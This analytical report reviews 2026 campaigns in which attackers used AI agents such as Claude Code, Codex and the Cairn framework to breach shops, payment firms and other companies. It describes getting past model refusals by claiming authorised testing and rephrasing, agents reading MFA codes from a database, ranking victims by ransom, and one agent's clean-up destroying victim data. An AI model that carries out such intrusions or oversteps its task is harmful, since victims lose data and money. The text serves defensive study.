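OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a server that an attacker had broken into and was using to attack other companies. A friend of the research group discovered the intrusion in the summer of 2026 and copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent, and records of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The agents ran on the server itself, so their logs preserved the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning.

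According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often "supplied only vague, low-skill prompts" and left Claude to research exposed services, look for vulnerabilities, write the attack code and check that it had worked. The attacker supplied the goal, but the agent made nearly all of what Cornish and Clarke call event decisions.

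The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation behind the best available when OALABS wrote. Opus 4.5 is older than Opus 4.6, which solved RAND's challenges. So a novice didn't need the newest model to break into these companies.

OALABS found nine policy violations in the Claude sessions and one in the Codex sessions. That is about 1% of sessions, far below the 12.2% of defenders' conversations in which Scale Labs found outright refusals. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a model can also decline in ordinary words without triggering a policy violation. The attacker presented the work as authorised security testing and rephrased the few requests that failed.

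The Claude installation came from an earlier victim, a software developer who used it on a rented server to build websites. The attacker broke into that server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it to another machine two weeks later. OALABS could reconstruct this because the attacker used the developer's Claude during the break-in, which left a record in the logs. Identity checks would not have helped, since they would have confirmed only that the developer was genuine.

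The attacker also asked Claude to estimate what ransom the stolen information might bring, and Claude ranked the companies by projected dollar amount in a report titled "Goldmine". These estimates aren't evidence that anyone paid a ransom. OALABS reports that the attacker also stole Bitcoin wallets and researched access brokers, so the attacker was still looking for ways to turn access into money.

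### A day of attempts on each shop

This attacker's logs show more about getting past a model's refusals than about getting past a victim's defences. A larger campaign that came to light in October 2026 provides better evidence about defences. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for unprotected control panels of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, counted more than 20 panels that attackers seemed to be using, and linked 14 of them to one Chinese-speaking attacker or group with over 1,100 attack projects.

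The operator gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. Its agents use a shared board to post each fact they discover and each step they plan. The other agents can read the board, and a person can add hints. Sela (2026) explains in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* that Cairn runs for hours, until it reaches the goal, runs out of time or somebody stops it.

The campaign against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan began on 25 September. The attacker's instructions described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Claims Journal reports that by mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into over 100, about 8%. The tokens cost an estimated $5,000, or about $4 per site tried.

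The earlier figure of $2 an hour for an agent's time counts only the roughly 23 hours that each successful attack took. If the failed attempts ran as long, the agents worked about 27,600 hours in total and cost about 18 cents an hour, with about 55 attacks running at once for three weeks. The real price is probably between 18 cents and $2 an hour, because some failed attempts must have ended early.

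The earlier model assumed that half of all targets had a weakness the agent could exploit in 23 hours on average. On that assumption, attempts of 23 hours each would have succeeded at about 32% of the shops, four times the actual share. Either far fewer than half the shops had a weakness these agents could find, or many attempts lasted less than 23 hours.

The agents didn't have to choose their own targets, something agents did badly in the test by Wiz and Irregular. Each agent started with a target worth some effort. A typical task stated that the sites were real shops with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and that a program had already checked that visitors could place orders.

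It is less certain which models the attackers used. Claims Journal describes both DeepSeek and Claude Code, a program that can run other companies' models. Fadda (2026) notes in *Dentro Cairn* that the name of one of the campaign's agents combines Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This suggests but doesn't prove that the agent ran DeepSeek's model through Claude Code. If the name is accurate, Anthropic's monitoring of its own models would not have covered these attacks.

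### When the main site held

In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a big company's public application. They then searched digital records for other systems connected to the company and found a control panel open to the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server behind it.

This is displacement within one victim, much like the burglars' moves within the Dutch housing estates, except that it happened before the agents had got in anywhere. Because the company had successfully protected its main application, the attack moved to a system it had probably thought less about.

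The agents had no reason to move to a different company, because their task named this one. Moving within the company took some tokens, and every agent on the project could use what the others had already learned about the target.

Some victims' accounts suggest that the agents ended up on minor systems. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hackers had reached a standalone site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site that an outside supplier ran for it, and the farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Companies have an interest in playing down a break-in, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took. But if these statements are accurate, barriers between those sites and the companies' main systems limited the damage.

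A company that wants to close the routes an agent can use therefore has to account for every system the public can associate with its name, including systems its suppliers run.

### An agent that gave up and an owner who did not

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the campaign closest to the FortiGate pattern. The attacker spoke Chinese, maintained an automated news feed about software flaws and claimed to be a security researcher, and so was not a novice. On 7 May, the attacker gave a task to DeepSeek, running in an agent program called Hermes. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from that session.

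The agent began with a known vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations. One ran a vulnerable version, but its owner had not turned on a setting that the attack needed. The agent concluded that it could exploit "probably 0" of them and decided to look for flaws in more widely used software.

The agent compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, which had 25,209 copies in China visible from the internet. It sampled about 100 of them, examined about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that anybody could fill in without logging in, but all the forms the agent found required a login. It scanned more than 50 other copies, found no usable form, and got into none of them.

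Four systems in this session ran software with a serious published flaw. The owners had not installed the update, but their settings blocked the attack route on all four. Unit 42 calls the margin narrow, since looser settings would have let the agent in.

The attacker was much more persistent in the attacks they ran by hand. They copied data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix equipment and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a tool for data analysis. Against one government body in Malaysia, they kept working for several days, adjusted the attack and came back through services that hid their location.

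The agent gave up sooner than its owner. Its task allowed any victim, so it lost nothing by leaving a difficult one, while the owner seems to have wanted something from that particular government body. Unit 42 also thinks the owner let the agent narrow its search to save on computing. Agents can keep going almost indefinitely, but whether they do depends on the goal someone gives them.

### Other campaigns

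Sela, of Gambit Security, used data from the attacker's server to reconstruct another campaign against online shops. It began in July 2026 and was still running in late September. Between 10 and 15 September the attacker launched 105 Cairn projects and compromised at least 27 companies. The attacker stole at least 600,000 unexpired card details from two companies and planted programs on five companies' sites to copy customers' card numbers.

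The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of attacking a company, whether or not the attack worked. If about a quarter of attacks succeeded, as the 27 and the 105 suggest, each success cost around $100, twice the October figure. A person still typed 1,951 prompts across 260 sessions, mostly a few words telling the agent to read a report or dig deeper. In one break-in, the agent got past multi-factor authentication by reading one-time codes from the website's database. In another case, its clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data, which shows that an agent can do more damage than its user intends.

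ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises a similar operation that SOCRadar found in November. The attacker examined 188 online merchants to find which companies handled their card payments, then sent agents against 26 payment and affiliate companies. The agents took card data from three. Five others had confirmed exposures, and the agents got into one more company's system but found no cards. The weaknesses included passwords that were trivial to guess and keys that companies had published by mistake.

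The same attacker generated about 129.6 million pairs of usernames and passwords for payment and betting sites, and the surviving logs record no successful login from them. This fits the prediction that closed routes hold up even when attempts take little effort, although the logs don't show how many pairs the attacker tried. The attacker still compromised the three companies that had left other routes open. SOCRadar had not seen the stolen cards for sale by the end of November.

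In other cases the agent worked more like an assistant. Claims Journal (2026) reported in August on chat logs from Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking extortion group that used the AI coding tool Cursor between 8 April and 21 May. Gambit linked the group to break-ins at seven organisations, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a Louisiana title insurer. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that many of the agent's commands failed at first and the hackers refined their instructions until some worked. Sela guessed that AI had made them 30 to 50% faster.

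In two earlier cases, attackers also persisted against a small number of victims. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code for extortion against organisations in several countries. According to the security company ThreatDown, the agent explored networks, collected passwords and automated the break-ins, so one person had the effect of a whole team. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes an attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government bodies from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. This attack overlapped almost exactly with the FortiGate campaign, so an attacker with AI models of the same period could spend weeks on a few victims.

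GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, recorded a campaign in September 2026 that aimed at many targets instead. Agents got into more than 223 systems running PaperCut, software that manages office printing, in about a day. When the attack program developed a fault, the agent found and repaired it, and the password theft continued. This ability removes one of the obstacles that stopped the FortiGate attacker, who could not work out why an attack had failed.

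The table compares the campaigns with the clearest records.

| Campaign | Models | Instructions | Way in | When blocked | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate, January–February 2026 | Claude and DeepSeek | Requests for plans and scripts | Reused passwords | Attacker moved to softer targets | Open server |
| OALABS, from February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex | Vague prompts | Flaws in exposed services | Attacker rephrased refused requests | Logs on a hijacked server |
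| Aur0ra, April–May 2026 | Agent in Cursor | Frequent, refined after failures | Remote-access connection in at least one case | Hackers tried new instructions | Chat logs left online |
| Unit 42, May 2026 | DeepSeek | One task, any victim | The agent found none | Agent switched to other software | Agent published its owner's files by mistake |
| Sela, July–September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek | Short prompts, a few per victim | Different flaws at each shop | Agents tried further routes for hours | Attacker's server |
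| Snorre, from September 2026 | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Under 100 characters | Flaws in shops and related sites | Agents looked for the victim's other systems | Open control panels |
| SOCRadar, November 2026 | DeepSeek | Standard prompt of a ready-made tool | Leaked keys, weak passwords, website flaws | Guessed logins failed, other routes worked | Open server |

These seven cases may not be independent. The last three all involve Cairn and payment cards or online shops, and the two against shops both had Chinese-speaking operators, so one group could be behind more than one of them. Cairn's users have also moved on to other victims. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports that attackers used Cairn to break into organisations in all three sectors.

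### Why some agents kept going

Better models explain only part of the difference from the FortiGate campaign. The attacker in the OALABS logs used a model from before that campaign ended and still got into 14 companies. The agent that gave up in May ran on a DeepSeek model, and the agents that kept trying for a day in October probably did too. The later version may have been more capable, but neither was among the strongest models of its time. A better model makes another attempt more likely to succeed, but it doesn't determine whether there will be one.

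The attacker's orders seem to explain more. In the October campaign each project had a victim and a goal, so an agent that failed had to look for another route to the same victim. The agent in May could choose any victim, and it moved on from difficult ones, as the FortiGate attacker had. Being a harder target than one's neighbour should therefore still help against an agent that is free to choose, but it gives little protection against one whose operator has assigned it a particular company.

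The cost of each attack limits how long that list can be. The FortiGate attacker had limited time, but the October attacker could leave dozens of attacks running at $4 a site and didn't need to pick the easiest sites. In early 2026, access brokers sold access to a company for about $439 on average. Even at a quarter of that price, access to a shop's website would be worth more than the $50 that each successful attack cost.

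The kind of target also differed. An attacker with a list of passwords has little else to try on a firewall's login page once the passwords fail. An online shop has search boxes, customer accounts, uploaded pictures and often software written for that shop alone. Each is a possible way in, so persistence is more likely to succeed. The FortiGate attacker might have been more persistent against shops, and Cairn's agents might have given up quickly on a well-configured firewall.

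The orders and the kind of target probably matter most, but this is a judgement, because the campaigns differ in all four respects at once. Researchers could separate these factors in a laboratory. They could give the same agent a simulated network with one strong company on it, then a network with the strong company among ten weak ones, and vary whether the instructions name the strong one. AISI already has ranges where this test could be run.

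### Does skill now come with persistence?

Fagerland, who has worked in computer security for nearly three decades, was impressed by how the October agents found and used the forgotten control panel, telling Reuters, "It's not script kiddie stuff." The agents that repaired their own attack program in September and read login codes from a database did similar work. In both cases, the agents did more than repeat a beginner's attempts many times.

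Most of the weaknesses the agents used were still ordinary. Trivial passwords and keys left in public code let attackers into payment companies in November, and a person with modest training could have found them. The agents' advantage there was looking everywhere. They also failed at about 92% of shops in the October campaign, possibly after a day's work on many of them.

It is unclear how much of the skill was the operators' own. Whoever ran the October campaign had built a system that automatically supplied checked targets, and the attacker in Sela's report linked three agent programs into one operation. Anthropic associates that kind of system-building with higher-risk attackers. However, all three programs were free to download, and one of them can write its own skills, so Sela's attacker may have had less to build than it seems.

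The OALABS attacker is the clearest case of a novice. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the same logs revealed the attacker's identity and location. The agent supplied the skills the attacker asked for, but the attacker apparently never asked how to stay hidden. Staying hidden requires different knowledge from breaking in, and an agent asked only to break in won't necessarily provide it.

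### The attackers nobody sees

Nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from mistakes like that one. Fagerland found open panels, Gambit and SOCRadar found servers, and the attacker Unit 42 studied lost control of their files when the agent shared the wrong folder. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a broader study, in which Cisco's Talos group examined prompt histories that hackers had exposed by accident. Talos notes that people who use AI models over the internet leave such logs on their own machines.

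The known cases mostly leave out attackers who protect their servers. Fagerland found that most agent control panels on the internet required a login, and suspected that state-backed groups know how to secure theirs. Careful attackers may also choose better targets, hide their agents' traffic and persist longer. If so, the known cases make attackers look less capable than they are.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, toward attacks that succeeded. If a novice's agent spends $100 and gets into nothing, nobody has a reason to write a report, so the published campaigns are mostly ones that worked. Operators can also delete records of their failures. Sela could examine only 48 of the 105 Cairn projects because the other 57 had been deleted. If those were mostly failures, the surviving projects would make the agents seem much more successful than they were.

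Agents can also report successes that didn't happen. Sela relied partly on the agents' claims, but checked a substantial part of them against stolen data and live break-ins and found those accurate. Reuters identified the October victims from the panels. Several companies confirmed an incident, but most of those Reuters contacted didn't reply. The figure of 100 break-ins therefore depends partly on what the agents wrote on their boards.

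AI companies see a different group of attackers, since they can find people who secure their servers but use a hosted model. Anthropic's data on these users included the 832 accounts that Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed. Anthropic also observed an espionage campaign in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-backed group attacked about thirty organisations and got into a small number. This skilled group, with a limited list of valuable targets, also failed at most of them, though it may have cared more about which ones it reached than how many. Neither kind of observer sees attackers who secure their servers and run downloaded models.

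The largest unknown is what protected the 1,100 or so shops that the October agents tried and didn't enter. Some may have had no flaw that the models could find. Others may have cut the agents off, and some attempts may have run out of time or still been under way when Fagerland counted. The reason matters to defenders, because a shop that the agents merely ran out of time on could be the next one they break into.

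The answer may be in Cairn's records, which include each fact its agents discover and each step they plan. The boards for the failed projects would show where the agents stopped at each shop, much as the FortiGate attacker's notes did. With more than 1,000 failures, researchers could compare the defences common among the unbreached shops with those of the hundred that were breached.
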